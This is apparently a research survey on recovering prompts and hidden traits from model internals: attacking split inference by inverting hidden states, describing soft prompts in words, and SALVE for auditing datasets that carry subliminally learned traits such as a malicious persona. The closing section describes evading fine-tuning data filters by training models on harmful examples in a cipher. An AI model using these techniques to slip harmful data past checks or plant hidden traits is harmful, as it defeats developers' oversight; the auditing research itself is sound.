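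In practice, collisions also seem to be rare among ordinary prompts. Using a pool of 100,000 texts and models with up to 8 billion weights, von Strauss found no two prompts with identical last-token states at the usual 16-bit precision. Rounding the states to 8 bits also produced no collisions. At 4 bits, 1,713 pairs collided in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the later layers.

Storing the weights in 4 bits, by contrast, changes the model, but its states can still have high precision. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models with 4-bit weights, and SipIt recovered all 50 test prompts from 4-bit versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Someone who wants to hide a prompt would therefore have to reduce the precision of the states, not just the weights.

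### Noise and other defences

A user's device could add random noise to the states before sending them, but SipIt tolerates some noise. Let Δ be the smallest distance between the states that any two candidate tokens would produce at a position. If the noise moves the observed state by less than Δ/2, the true token's state is still the closest to it, and SipIt, with a suitable tolerance, recovers the prompt.

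Fan and colleagues measured how much noise ActInv could withstand. On Qwen3-0.6B, 94.5% of the tokens it returned were correct with Gaussian noise of variance 0.1, but only 3.6% were correct with a variance of 1. Noise with a variance of 1 also ruined the model's answers. For example, when asked why some people enjoy horror films, the model wrote about the value of an investment.

Setting the smallest half of the numbers to zero still left 92.9% of the returned tokens correct. Combining this with more layers on the device lowered that share from 99.8% with two layers to 77.7% with seven.

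Deliberately chosen noise protects the input better than random noise. Fan and colleagues propose a defence called PriPert, which searches for changes that make reconstruction as hard as possible while altering the server's output as little as possible. In their example about horror films, the strongest version reduced ActInv's reconstruction to gibberish while the model still answered the question.

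An attacker who knows about a defence can sometimes work around it. Politis and Pappas compressed each 768-number state to between 64 and 256 numbers, then included the compression step in the attacker's optimisation. The attack still recovered 19% to 69% of tokens on average, depending on the layer.

Exact match counts only complete recoveries, so it can make a defence look better than it is. One defence blends each internal state with a decoy from an earlier batch. It reduced complete recoveries to at most 1.5% of passages, but the attack still recovered 83% to 91% of tokens and about half to two-thirds of people's names.

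### Partial observation

SipIt needs the states at every position, which a server in split inference receives anyway. With only the last state, it can't check tokens one at a time, because that state depends on all of them. The theorem implies that the last state is enough in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for that case to future work.

The next-token scores, which the model computes from the last state, also provide evidence about the input. SODA, the relaxation method of Skapars and colleagues, recovered some natural texts of up to 17 tokens from these scores alone, but no existing method does this reliably. Text responses reveal even less about the input than the scores do.

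The attacker may also lack the exact weights. Politis and Pappas fine-tuned GPT-2 and gave the attacker only the original public version of the user's layers. This attack recovered 94.2% of tokens, compared with 94.8% when the attacker had the fine-tuned layers.

Someone without any weights for those layers can still send their own text through the system, collect the resulting states and train a model to predict tokens from them. Fan and colleagues tested such an attack on Qwen3-8B, where it scored 43%, compared with 99.5% for ActInv.

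Split training exposes more than split inference because the server also sends gradients back to the user's device, and these gradients contain information about the next token. When Politis and Pappas let the attacker use the gradients as well as the hidden states, exact recovery of 32-token passages rose from 13.7% to 37.8%.

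## Describing a soft prompt in plain language

Rounding assumes that each vector in a soft prompt stands for one token, but twenty vectors may together encode an instruction that takes three words to write out, or fifty. Verbalisation avoids this assumption by having a language model describe the soft prompt as a whole, at any length. Because a language model writes the description, it is usually readable, whether or not it is accurate.

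Researchers check these descriptions in two ways. If they know which task the soft prompt learned, they can compare the description with that task. They can also replace the soft prompt with the description and see how much of the behaviour remains. The second check works even when nobody knows the true prompt, because it needs only examples of the behaviour.

### Copying internal states into a second prompt

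The most direct approach is to give the model the soft prompt and ask it to write out its instructions, but the model often answers with a generic prompt, as Hu and colleagues found. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2025), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, introduced a less direct method called InSPEcT:

1. Run the model on the soft prompt and record the hidden states at one layer.
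2. Write a second prompt that lists a few unrelated tasks with their class labels, such as "Identify the emotion expressed in this text: joy, sadness, anger, fear". End it with one placeholder "x" for each vector in the soft prompt.
3. Run the model on the second prompt and, at a chosen layer, overwrite the states of the placeholders with the recorded ones.
4. Let the model continue writing. If it treats the copied states as one more task in the list, it will write out that task in the same format.

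Ramati and colleagues trained soft prompts of 7 to 56 vectors on SST-2, SST-5, AGNews, Subj and TREC, the five classification datasets from the waywardness experiments. They left TREC out of the results because its soft prompts performed poorly and their descriptions were also poor. They scored each description by the share of class labels it named and by ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a set of correct descriptions on a scale from 0 to 1.

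The best descriptions named every label and had an overlap of 0.8 to 0.9. A soft prompt for AGNews, for example, produced "Identify the topic of this article: technology, business, sports, world". Within each task, the descriptions improved as the soft prompt became more accurate during training. Longer soft prompts also gave better descriptions, perhaps because each vector has to hold fewer features of the task.

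Word overlap tends to overstate a description's accuracy. Four graduate students rated the accuracy of 218 descriptions from 1 to 4, and their ratings correlated with the overlap scores at 0.66. But they gave only a 2 to 18 of the 36 descriptions with an overlap above 0.8.

The list of example tasks affects the format of the descriptions but doesn't seem to supply their content. When Ramati and colleagues removed the list or replaced it with "Lorem ipsum" filler text, the model could still produce relevant labels, though in a jumble. With no list, one soft prompt for SST-2 led the model to write about a reviewer who seemed very positive about a film.

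InSPEcT can also reveal how a soft prompt does its task. SNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs in which a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from the other. Some words are much more common with one answer than with the others, so a model can learn to rely on them. Ramati and colleagues changed the second prompt to ask which features the task uses, and these words began to appear in the descriptions early in training. The model tended to choose the associated answer too often when a description contained one of the words, but showed no such bias on average when it didn't.

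### Using the description as a prompt

Ramati and colleagues also tried a few accurate descriptions as prompts in place of the soft prompts:

| Dataset | Description | Accuracy with soft prompt | Accuracy with description |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | A list of five news topics | 95% | 8.4% |
| SST-2 | A request to identify the sentiment as positive, negative or neutral | 90% | 75% |
| Subj | A definition of "subjective" | 96% | 62% |

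AGNews has four classes, so random guessing would score about 25%. The description listed all four, plus "Entertainment", but included no instruction to choose one, so the model probably wrote something other than a label in most cases. Ramati and colleagues say they designed InSPEcT to explain soft prompts, not to replace them. A description can therefore be accurate and still fail this test because it isn't worded as an instruction.

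### Training a translator

InSPEcT relies on whatever ability a model already has to describe soft prompts. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) instead trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that uses the soft prompts, to read one soft prompt at a time and write the matching task description.

Each training example for the translator is a soft prompt trained on its own task, so this approach needs many tasks. For classification, Kongsomjit and colleagues had another language model invent 5,500 of them. Each task has 100 sentences for each of five related labels, such as music, films, books, art and software. The researchers trained a soft prompt of 20 vectors on each task, and the translator learned to turn those vectors into the list of labels.

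On tasks held back from training, the translator named 80% of the correct labels (a recall of 0.80). Its F1 score, which also penalises wrong labels, was 0.68. For a soft prompt that sorts sentences about the drum, piano, violin, flute and guitar, it listed all five and added "harp, cello, banjo". The extra instruments suggest that the translator decodes some labels from the vectors and fills in others that are related to them.

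InSPEcT scored zero on both measures. For the instruments, it produced a task about whether Shakespeare or Marlowe wrote a text. That task is one of the stock examples in its second prompt, so the copied states seem to have had little influence.

The choice of layers may explain some of this failure. InSPEcT needs one layer to copy from and one to copy to, which gives 1,024 combinations in this model, and most of them produce nonsense. Kongsomjit and colleagues used a single combination for all the invented tasks because a full search would have taken about 95 days of computing. InSPEcT did much better on the five datasets from the original paper, where a full search took only about two hours:

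| Dataset | Translator, recall | Translator, F1 | InSPEcT, recall | InSPEcT, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SST-5 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Subj | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| AGNews | 1.00 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| TREC | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

But this search picks the layers whose output best matches the correct description, which someone investigating an unknown soft prompt doesn't have.

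The two papers disagree about whether a soft prompt has to work well before a model can describe it. Kongsomjit and colleagues found good descriptions of soft prompts with low accuracy. One soft prompt was for classifying sentences as being about pity, empathy, compassion, mercy or sorrow. The model using it was right only 41% of the time, yet the translator listed all five labels and nothing else. They suggest that the soft prompt may contain the right instructions and that the model is too small to follow them.

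Another possible reason is that the labels are nearly synonyms, so a soft prompt could encode all five without helping the model choose between them. If so, the findings may be compatible. Ramati and colleagues compared soft prompts for the same task, where higher accuracy usually means the soft prompt has learned more. Across different tasks, accuracy also depends on how hard the task is.

### Translating more varied tasks

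Kongsomjit and colleagues trained a second translator on 539 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection that includes summarisation, translation and question writing, each with instructions written by people. They tested it on another 96 tasks by giving its descriptions to Llama as prompts. They scored Llama's answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how closely their wording matches the expected answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

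The translator's descriptions scored 0.22, compared with 0.70 for the soft prompts and about 0.09 for InSPEcT's descriptions. Kongsomjit and colleagues got the 0.22 by sampling ten descriptions of each soft prompt and keeping the one that did best on the task's training examples. Without this selection, the translator scored 0.18. Training it on ten paraphrases of each instruction had raised that score from 0.12.

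The translator is probably better than the gap between 0.22 and 0.70 suggests. In a related check on the training tasks, the human-written instructions scored only 0.236, and paraphrases of them scored 0.269. Those were different tasks, so the scores aren't directly comparable. But on the held-out tasks, a quarter of the translator's descriptions did at least as well as the human instructions. Part of the gap may therefore come from limits on how much a short text can convey, and even a perfect translator might not close it.

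The scoring probably widens the gap too. If the expected answer is "B" and the model replies "The correct option is B", the answer is right, but the usual version of ROUGE-L gives it only 0.33. A soft prompt trained on hundreds of examples can teach the model to reply with only the letter, while a description may not mention the format.

Many of the descriptions were partly right. In one task, the model receives two sentences joined by "because" and has to answer "plausible" or "not plausible". The translator correctly identified both labels and the task of judging explanations, but wrongly described them as explanations for a "plot hole or inconsistency". A reader could not tell from this description which parts were wrong. Even so, 84% of the translator's descriptions did at least as well as a generic prompt that asked only for the best prediction of the output, compared with 47% for InSPEcT.

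Kongsomjit and colleagues also gave the descriptions to gpt-4o-mini, a closed model from OpenAI. The translator's descriptions, the human instructions and the generic prompt all scored higher than they had on Llama, while InSPEcT's descriptions fell below the generic prompt.

Kongsomjit and colleagues tested the translator only on soft prompts for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and assume that any other base model would need a new translator. Training one takes about three days on a single high-end GPU, including the time to make the soft prompts.

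A more serious limitation for an auditor is that the translator learned from descriptions of the intended tasks. If a soft prompt has learned a shortcut, like the suspicious words in SNLI, the translator was never trained to mention it. Kongsomjit and colleagues acknowledge that their translator describes the task, not how the soft prompt solves it. They suggest building new training tasks out of smaller steps, so that a translator could learn to list the steps.

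### Asking a model what a new word means

One can also make the soft prompt easier to ask about. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) adds one new word to a model's vocabulary and trains only that word's vector, which makes it a soft prompt of length one. The word always appears in an ordinary sentence, such as "Give me a ~ answer", where "~" stands for the new word, so the model learns it as an adjective and one can ask for its synonyms or definition.

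Hewitt and colleagues trained seven such words for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google. Each word had 2,100 training examples. Each example contained a question that ended by asking for a "~" answer, a response with the desired behaviour, such as flattering the user, and a response with the model's normal behaviour. Training made the first response more likely relative to the second, and no example described the behaviour in words.

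They then asked the model twelve questions about the word, requesting synonyms, descriptions of such answers, or an instruction that would cause the same behaviour. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger model, to condense the replies into one instruction, and also gave it the first model's replies to almost the same questions without the new word for comparison.

To check the result, Hewitt and colleagues used what they call plug-in evaluation, which replaces the new word with the description and measures the behaviour again. They report how much of the gap between the model's normal responses and the training responses each version closes:

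score = (result − normal behaviour) / (training data − normal behaviour)

A score of 0% means no effect, and a score above 100% means that the behaviour is even stronger than in the training data.

| Behaviour | New word | Long description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Overusing the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
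| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing to answer | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

On average, the long descriptions worked almost as well as the words they described. This is much better than the translator's 0.22 against 0.70, but the behaviours here are far simpler. Most fit in a short sentence, and the score measures only one property of the response.

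A description can also score well while describing a different behaviour from the one in the training data. The training data for wrong answers contained factually incorrect or badly flawed responses. The description was an instruction to reply with a random word or string of characters, to refuse, or to make spelling mistakes. Such replies are wrong, which would explain the score of 127%, but the description would mislead a reader about the training data.

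Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini based the part of the instruction about overusing the word "like" on the model's replies. If so, the description came mostly from the model's behaviour, and little of it came from the model's own account of the new word.

The individual synonyms seem to reflect the word a vector started from as well as the behavior it was trained to produce, a weakness that rounding shares. The vector for overusing "like" started as a copy of the vector for "single", and the model's synonyms for it included "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". The vector for short answers started from "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate".

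The starting word doesn't always dominate. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) trained two words for Mistral 7B, both starting from "general". The model's synonyms for the word that produces short answers included "brief" and "succinct", and its synonyms for the word that produces answers suitable for children included "childlike" and "simple". But when asked to describe the second word, the model sometimes invented words such as "Mutexpoitary" and "Poornessily". Park and colleagues think these were attempts to write the new word itself, which had appeared in questions but never in responses.

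Hewitt and colleagues use the term "machine-only synonyms" for synonyms that look wrong to people but work on models. In an informal test, they asked Gemma for synonyms of a word that produces one-sentence answers, and one of its suggestions was "lack". When they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length of its responses fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced the median length of Gemini 2.5 Flash's responses from 37 sentences to 4.

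However, Gemma's explanation that the new word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" was false. Only the test showed that "lack" was related to the behaviour, so even suggestions that look like mistakes are worth testing.

### Where the description comes from

A description can also work well as a prompt without containing anything from the soft prompt, because the model may have inferred the task from the examples it saw. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* includes a control for this. Its soft prompts are one to three vectors that help a model find objects in images. When asked what the vectors meant, the model usually identified them as a space character, which was their starting point. When asked in the setting used for training, with an image and a query, it listed the positions of objects instead of explaining anything.

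The researchers got around this by asking the model to describe the objects in each training image before locating them. The model then condensed the descriptions into one instruction, which they tested without the soft prompt. It scored an average of 12.5 out of 100 over 20 datasets, compared with 14.7 for the soft prompts. But when they repeated the procedure with no soft prompt at any stage, the resulting instruction scored 12.2, so nearly all of the first instruction's value came from having the model describe the images and summarise its descriptions.

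The average difference of 0.3 combines larger gains and losses. Using the soft prompt improved the instruction on ten datasets, by an average of 1.9 points, and made it worse on the other ten, by an average of 1.4. The largest gain was 4.1 points, on aerial photographs. These results come from single training runs, and the researchers treat differences of less than about one point on a dataset as ties.

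Kongsomjit and colleagues' translator is less prone to this problem because its input is only the vectors, not examples of the task. The examples do, however, help to choose among its ten attempts.

The object-detection study also found an exception to the rule that text transfers between models better than vectors do. The researchers loaded soft prompts trained on Qwen3-VL-8B, unchanged, into a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B. Both the vectors and their descriptions lost much of their effect there, but the descriptions lost more. The vectors scored 11.6 and the descriptions 9.3, and the vectors did better on 18 of the 20 datasets.

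### Combining several ordinary prompts

Perhaps no single text matches a soft prompt, but a mixture of texts does. A proposal on an online forum in 2026 was to take a collection of ordinary prompts s₁ to sₖ and give each one a weight, so that together they reproduce the soft prompt's probability for every possible next token t:

log p(t) = w₁ log p(t | s₁) + … + wₖ log p(t | sₖ) + constant

The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. A weight can be negative, which steers the model away from what that prompt would produce. A soft prompt for positive reviews might be written as 0.8 times "Write a positive review" minus 0.4 times "Write a negative review". Once the prompts are fixed, the best weights are easy to find, because the KL divergence has no local minima where a search could get stuck.

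The difficulty is choosing the prompts. The proposal mentioned a dictionary of about 20 to 100, and one reader objected that this is far too few. A soft prompt could encode an instruction as specific as naming a US state with an odd number of electoral votes, and no mixture of general prompts about style or sentiment would reproduce that. The proposer replied that the 20 to 100 prompts would come from a much larger dictionary. But finding the right ones would still mean searching through an enormous number of possible texts. Another reader suggested training a model to propose candidates. The proposer set out a series of experiments but expected them to show that the idea was bad, and doesn't appear to have published any results.

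## Recovering the prompt behind a training dataset

Testing a description by using it as a prompt can also guide the model as it writes the description. Hu and colleagues do this in SALVE (Search-Aided Latent Verbalization), a method that recovers the hidden instructions behind a training dataset. They test it mainly on data in which people and other models can find no trace of those instructions.

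### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered that a model can pick up a trait from data that seem to have nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning. The usual experiment goes like this:

1. Give a model, the teacher, a system prompt telling it that it loves cats.
2. Ask it to continue thousands of short number sequences, such as "796, 689, 494".
3. Discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
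4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining replies, without the teacher's system prompt.
5. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often says "cat", but how often depends heavily on the training method. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained students on 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher. The students said "cat" 3% of the time after full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, and 87% of the time after training only a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a very small add-on to the frozen weights. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, had concluded that LoRA itself causes the effect, but Feng and colleagues found that full fine-tuning also transmits the preference if the student sees far more data.

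The effect also depends on the student's own system prompt. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned students on data from a wolf-loving teacher, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. Up to 98% of the students' answers mentioned wolves when the test used the same system prompt, compared with about 1% when it used the model's default system prompt, which calls it Qwen.

Cloud and colleagues asked language models to identify the animal from the number sequences, and the models couldn't. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, offer a reason. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy version as both teacher and student. The students' preferences then shifted 1.9 times as much as without the noise in one model and 1.3 times as much in another. If models learned the link between an animal and certain numbers from human writing,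 noise should have weakened it. The link therefore seems to be largely an accident of one model's weights, so another model would have no way to infer it.

Filtering can fail even with ordinary text. In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), hidden traits survived 11 defences that filter or alter the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. Feng and colleagues note that follow-up work found subtle traces of the traits in that data, and that people and models could often spot these traces by reading. The number sequences are therefore a harder test for a recovery method.

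### Why the true prompt should fit best

Fine-tuning a student changes its weights to lower the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the teacher's replies, while the system prompt stays the same. Hu and colleagues instead freeze the weights and search for the system prompt that lowers this loss most. The true prompt is the only minimum of this recovery objective.

The argument holds even if the replies never mention cats, as long as the system prompt changes the probabilities of some numbers. Each reply is then weak evidence about the prompt, and the evidence adds up over thousands of replies.

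The experiments don't meet the proof's assumptions about the data. Each dataset has only 10,000 replies. With the default settings of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model in the main experiments, the sampler keeps only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, narrows them to the smallest set that covers 80% of the probability, and penalises repetition. The format filter then removes some replies.

We can see why this matters by writing q for the distribution that the data really come from. The loss becomes

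L(s) = constant + KL( q(· | x) ‖ p(· | x, s) ), averaged over the queries x.

The best prompt is now the one that brings the model closest to q, which may not be the true prompt. Cutting off unlikely tokens makes q more predictable than the teacher was, so a prompt that makes the model more confident could fit better. Similarly, the filter could favour a prompt with strict formatting instructions. In practice, the true prompt still had a lower loss than the average prompt from each method Hu and colleagues tried, for all four animals, so the main obstacle seems to be finding the prompt.

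### How SALVE works

SALVE first trains a soft prompt of 128 vectors where the system prompt normally goes. Training takes 2,500 steps, or four passes through the 10,000 examples. The vectors start as random noise with the same spread as the model's token embeddings, so there is no starting word for the description to repeat.

In the next stage, Hu and colleagues ask the same model to write out its system prompt, using four handwritten requests such as "Reply with your system prompt in double quotes and nothing else." They also supply the first few characters of the answer, for instance an opening quotation mark, so that the model starts without a preamble. This is similar to neologism learning, in which researchers train one new word and ask the model to define it.

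Because a single request often produces only a generic prompt, SALVE builds the answer one sentence at a time with a beam search, which develops several drafts in parallel:

1. Start with four empty drafts.
2. With the soft prompt in place, have the model write 16 possible next sentences for each draft, choosing one of the four requests at random each time.
3. Remove the soft prompt, use each extended draft as the system prompt, and measure the loss on a fixed set of 256 training examples.
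4. Keep the four drafts with the lowest loss.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 12 rounds, then return the best draft from any round.

The search scores at most 4 × 16 × 12 = 768 drafts, and fewer in practice because SALVE skips invalid sentences. It can abandon a bad draft early because the loss of the first few sentences generally predicts the loss of the finished text.

SALVE chooses among whole sentences that the model wrote, rather than changing one token at a time as GCG does. The soft prompt makes it likely that some of these sentences are about the right subject.

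### The comparison with other text optimisers

Hu and colleagues made one dataset each for cats, dogs, eagles and owls, and ran each method five times on each dataset, for a total of 20 runs per method. The methods included GCG, the relaxation methods GBDA and PGD, SALVE's precursor LARGO, and OPRO. In OPRO, another language model, here GPT-5.4-mini, reads a few training examples and the best earlier prompts with their scores, then proposes new prompts. OPRO tried 400 prompts per run.

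The losses of the empty prompt and the true prompt differ by 0.113, so we can express each result as the share of that gap it closes. SALVE closes (0.523 − 0.437) / 0.113, or 76%. The table also shows how often the model named the target animal as its favourite when given the recovered prompt.

| Prompt | Loss | Share of gap closed | Answers naming the animal | Recovered prompts naming the animal |
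|---|---|---|---|---|
| True prompt | 0.410 | 100% | 98% | |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 76% | 88% | 18 of 20 |
| SALVE without beam search | 0.441 | 73% | 86% | 18 of 20 |
| LARGO | 0.449 | 65% | 38% | 7 of 20 |
| GBDA | 0.452 | 63% | 9% | 0 of 20 |
| PGD | 0.461 | 55% | 7% | 0 of 20 |
| GCG | 0.470 | 47% | 7% | 0 of 20 |
| Empty prompt | 0.523 | 0% | 4% | |
| OPRO | 0.551 | −25% | 9% | 0 of 20 |

SALVE's best prompt for the cat data describes an enthusiastic assistant "with a profound love for cats". SALVE recovered the meaning of the true prompt but not its exact wording, and its version is longer. It also used the least compute of the gradient-based methods, at 1.5 GPU-hours per run, compared with 2.2 for GBDA and 4.0 for GCG.

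OPRO's prompts were readable but generic. They contained advice about number puzzles and formatting, and they fit the data worse than no prompt did. GPT-5.4-mini was given examples from the same data and never named an animal, so SALVE almost certainly got the animal from the soft prompt.

GBDA closed 63% of the loss gap, not far behind SALVE, yet its garbled prompts hardly changed the model's favourite animal. Its best string for the cat data includes "Animals", "likes" and "loving" among unrelated fragments. On the owl data, LARGO never named owls in five runs but closed an average of 66% of the gap, and its best prompt was about a passion for "Bumblebee like birds". Most of the gap may therefore come from general features of the true prompt, such as its enthusiasm or its focus on an animal, rather than from the particular animal.

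A prompt about the wrong animal can fit almost as well as one about the right animal, which is a problem for an auditor. One safeguard is to repeat the search from different random starts and check whether the same subject keeps coming up, as it did in most of SALVE's runs.

The bumblebee prompt is also relevant to a prediction by Hadley and Gultepe. They compare a teacher to a random network, in which prompts with similar meanings need not produce similar numbers, and argue that tracing data back through such a network may not recover a prompt close in meaning to the true one. SALVE's results suggest that, at least in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, prompts close in meaning to the true one do tend to have low losses.

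The beam search made little difference here, since generating many complete answers and keeping the best one also named the animal in 18 of 20 runs. Adding a fluency penalty to GCG or GBDA made the text slightly more readable, but the text fitted the data much worse and still never named the animal.

### When the instruction shows in the data

The other optimisers might have failed because Hu and colleagues had set them up badly. To check this, they repeated the experiment with a teacher told to use only numbers made of the digits 6 and 7, a pattern that is easy to see in replies such as "766, 777, 666". They ran each method five times with the same settings as before.

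| Prompt | Loss | Share of gap closed | Numbers that follow the rule | Recovered prompts mentioning 6 or 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True prompt | 0.138 | 100% | 97% | |
| SALVE | 0.208 | 94% | 99% | 5 of 5 |
| LARGO | 0.259 | 89% | 96% | 5 of 5 |
| GCG | 0.334 | 82% | 78% | 4 of 5 |
| OPRO | 0.429 | 74% | 95% | 5 of 5 |
| PGD | 0.742 | 46% | 3% | 2 of 5 |
| GBDA | 0.924 | 29% | 1% | 1 of 5 |
| Empty prompt | 1.252 | 0% | 1% | |

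OPRO went from never naming the trait to naming it every time, because a language model can infer this rule from the examples. GCG's best string was still garbled, but it contained the words "digits", "use" and "only" next to the two digits. These methods can evidently recover an instruction when it has a large and obvious effect on the data. Here, the gap between the true and empty prompts is about ten times as large as it was for the animals.

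OPRO's prompts also made the model follow the rule more often than GCG's did, even though their loss was higher. A readable instruction tells the model what to do in general, while a garbled string may fit particular features of the training examples.

### Data from which students learn nothing

Many models don't acquire the trait when researchers train them on this kind of data. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, studied which traits transfer. They measured the average shift a trait prompt causes in the teacher's hidden states, then added that shift to a model without the prompt. When the shift alone couldn't make the model prefer an animal, as with rabbits and giraffes, students generally didn't learn the preference from the numbers either.

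A dataset can contain information about a trait even when a student trained on it fails to learn that trait. Hu and colleagues ran SALVE on animal datasets from four models, including two versions of Llama 3 whose students hardly changed when trained in the usual way. SALVE reliably identified the animal whether or not the student had learned to prefer it.

They therefore suspected that the usual training method makes it hard for a student to absorb what amounts to a new system prompt, and they tried two ways to make it easier. First, they added 16 meaningless tokens, either random ones or emojis, to the student's system prompt during both training and testing, so that training could store the new instruction in the model's processing of these tokens. Second, they trained only the embedding matrix. The system prompt is the same in every example, so changing the embeddings of its tokens is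 much like tuning a soft prompt, except that the changes also apply wherever else those tokens appear.

Both methods strengthened subliminal learning and produced it in the Llama models. Training only the matrix that turns the final hidden state into token scores didn't have a comparable effect, even though that matrix has as many weights as the embedding matrix.

So a dataset may be unsafe even if a student trained on it shows nothing unusual. Another developer could bring out the trait by training on the same data with different settings, as the jump from 3% to 87% in Feng and colleagues' experiment also suggests.

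### Mixed data

A real training set usually comes from several sources. Hu and colleagues replaced different shares of the animal datasets with unrelated number sequences, which they either generated at random or took from a teacher with no animal preference. They then trained students and ran SALVE four times on each mixture.

SALVE began to name the animal at about the proportion of biased data where the students' preferences began to rise. The exception was the eagle data, where students tended to give "Qwen", the name of the model, as their favourite animal. The heavily diluted mixtures also serve as a control, since they show that whether SALVE names an animal depends on the data.

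However, the filler was always more number sequences. In a dataset that also included conversations and code, a prompt could lower the loss much more by describing those, and SALVE might return that description instead of the hidden trait.

### Steered teachers

The theory assumes that a prompt produced the data, but a trait can come from elsewhere. *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) trains a vector that makes the model give a chosen answer, then adds it to the teacher's hidden states while the teacher writes numbers without a special system prompt. The vector passed on animal preferences in all four models tested, whereas a system prompt did so clearly in only one.

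Hu and colleagues made such datasets for nine animals and three models and ran SALVE four times on each, for 108 runs. Only 22 of the final prompts named the animal: 14 of 36 for Qwen, 5 of 36 for Llama and 3 of 36 for OLMo. The beam search did help in this setting, since only 9 of 108 runs succeeded without it.

In another 36 runs, the soft prompt led the model to write a draft that named the animal, but the search chose a more generic draft because it had a lower loss. In the remaining 50 runs, no draft named the animal.

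Even the count of 22 successes overstates what a reader could learn, because Hu and colleagues counted any prompt that contained the animal's name or a synonym. One successful prompt for the eagle data repeats "eagle", "falcon", "hawk" and "owl" many times, and one for the dog data is a request for a sentence using the words "dog, cat, owner, park, play". Someone who didn't already know the right animal couldn't identify it from either prompt.

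A poor result is expected here because there is no true prompt to find. Steered hidden states provably almost never match those of any real prompt, which suggests that a text can at best approximate the teacher. Hadley and Gultepe also found that students of steered teachers learn something close to the steering vector at the layer where it was applied, while students of prompted teachers do not. But Blank and colleagues found that students of prompted teachers do learn a vector that matches the average effect of the teacher's prompt. The two papers used different models and built their comparison vectors differently, so their findings may not directly conflict.

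For steered data, recovering the vector seems better than recovering a prompt. Morgulis and Hewitt froze the model and trained a single vector to predict the numbers. The trained vector pointed in nearly the same direction as the original. They then added it to the model at various strengths and asked neutral questions, and a language model's summaries of the answers accurately described the hidden trait. But an auditor usually won't know how a trait got into the teacher, so they may need to try both methods.

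### Preference data

A hidden trait can also enter a dataset through the choice of examples, even if nobody writes anything new. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026) introduced a method for this called logit-linear selection. It starts from an ordinary preference dataset, in which each example has a query, a preferred response and a rejected response. Write

m(s) = log p(preferred | query, s) − log p(rejected | query, s)

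for how strongly a model with system prompt s favours the preferred response. The method scores each example by m(s⋆) − m(no prompt), where s⋆ describes the trait, and keeps the highest-scoring examples. These look unrelated to the trait, but models trained on them acquire it, even models with a different design from the one that did the scoring.

Hu and colleagues used a small model, OLMo-2-1B, to pick 25,000 examples out of 740,000. They made one selection for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and one for a malicious persona. They then ran SALVE three times on each selection with each of five models, replacing the NLL with the loss from direct preference optimisation (DPO), the usual training method for such data. This loss falls as m(s) − m(no prompt) rises.

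The theory is weaker here. Hu and colleagues prove that s⋆ minimises a modified DPO loss, in which each example has a target probability based on its score, but they don't show that it is the only minimum. The target probabilities for the selected examples would average about 0.73. Ordinary DPO sets every target probability to 1, so a prompt with a stronger effect on the model than s⋆ gets a lower loss.

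The recovered prompts rarely use the same words as s⋆, so Hu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 read each one and make five predictions about how training on the data would change a model's behaviour. In a separate step, the same model judged whether any of the predictions matched the trait. A prompt's score is its success rate over ten such trials.

| Trait | Average score, SALVE | Average score, without beam search |
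|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Malicious persona | 0.75 | 0.44 |

In control runs on randomly chosen examples, SALVE returned mostly generic prompts that scored zero, but one run returned an empty prompt that scored 0.4 for sycophancy. The auditing model evidently guesses sycophancy quite often when it has no information, so a middling score for that trait is weak evidence. This doesn't affect scores for the malicious persona, since every control prompt scored zero for it.

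Some of the text in the recovered prompts is invented. In one prompt for the sycophancy data, a promise to give only compliments is followed by "I'm very judgmental about carbs". Qwen's prompts often switch into Chinese, and one includes a made-up name for its malicious character. The main theme is right in these cases, but the prompts don't show which details came from the data and which came from the model.

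### Enciphered training data

Companies that let customers fine-tune their models usually check the training data for harmful content. An attacker can get around this by first teaching the model a cipher with harmless examples and then training it on harmful examples written in that cipher. One such cipher hides each word of a message at the end of a line of poetry.

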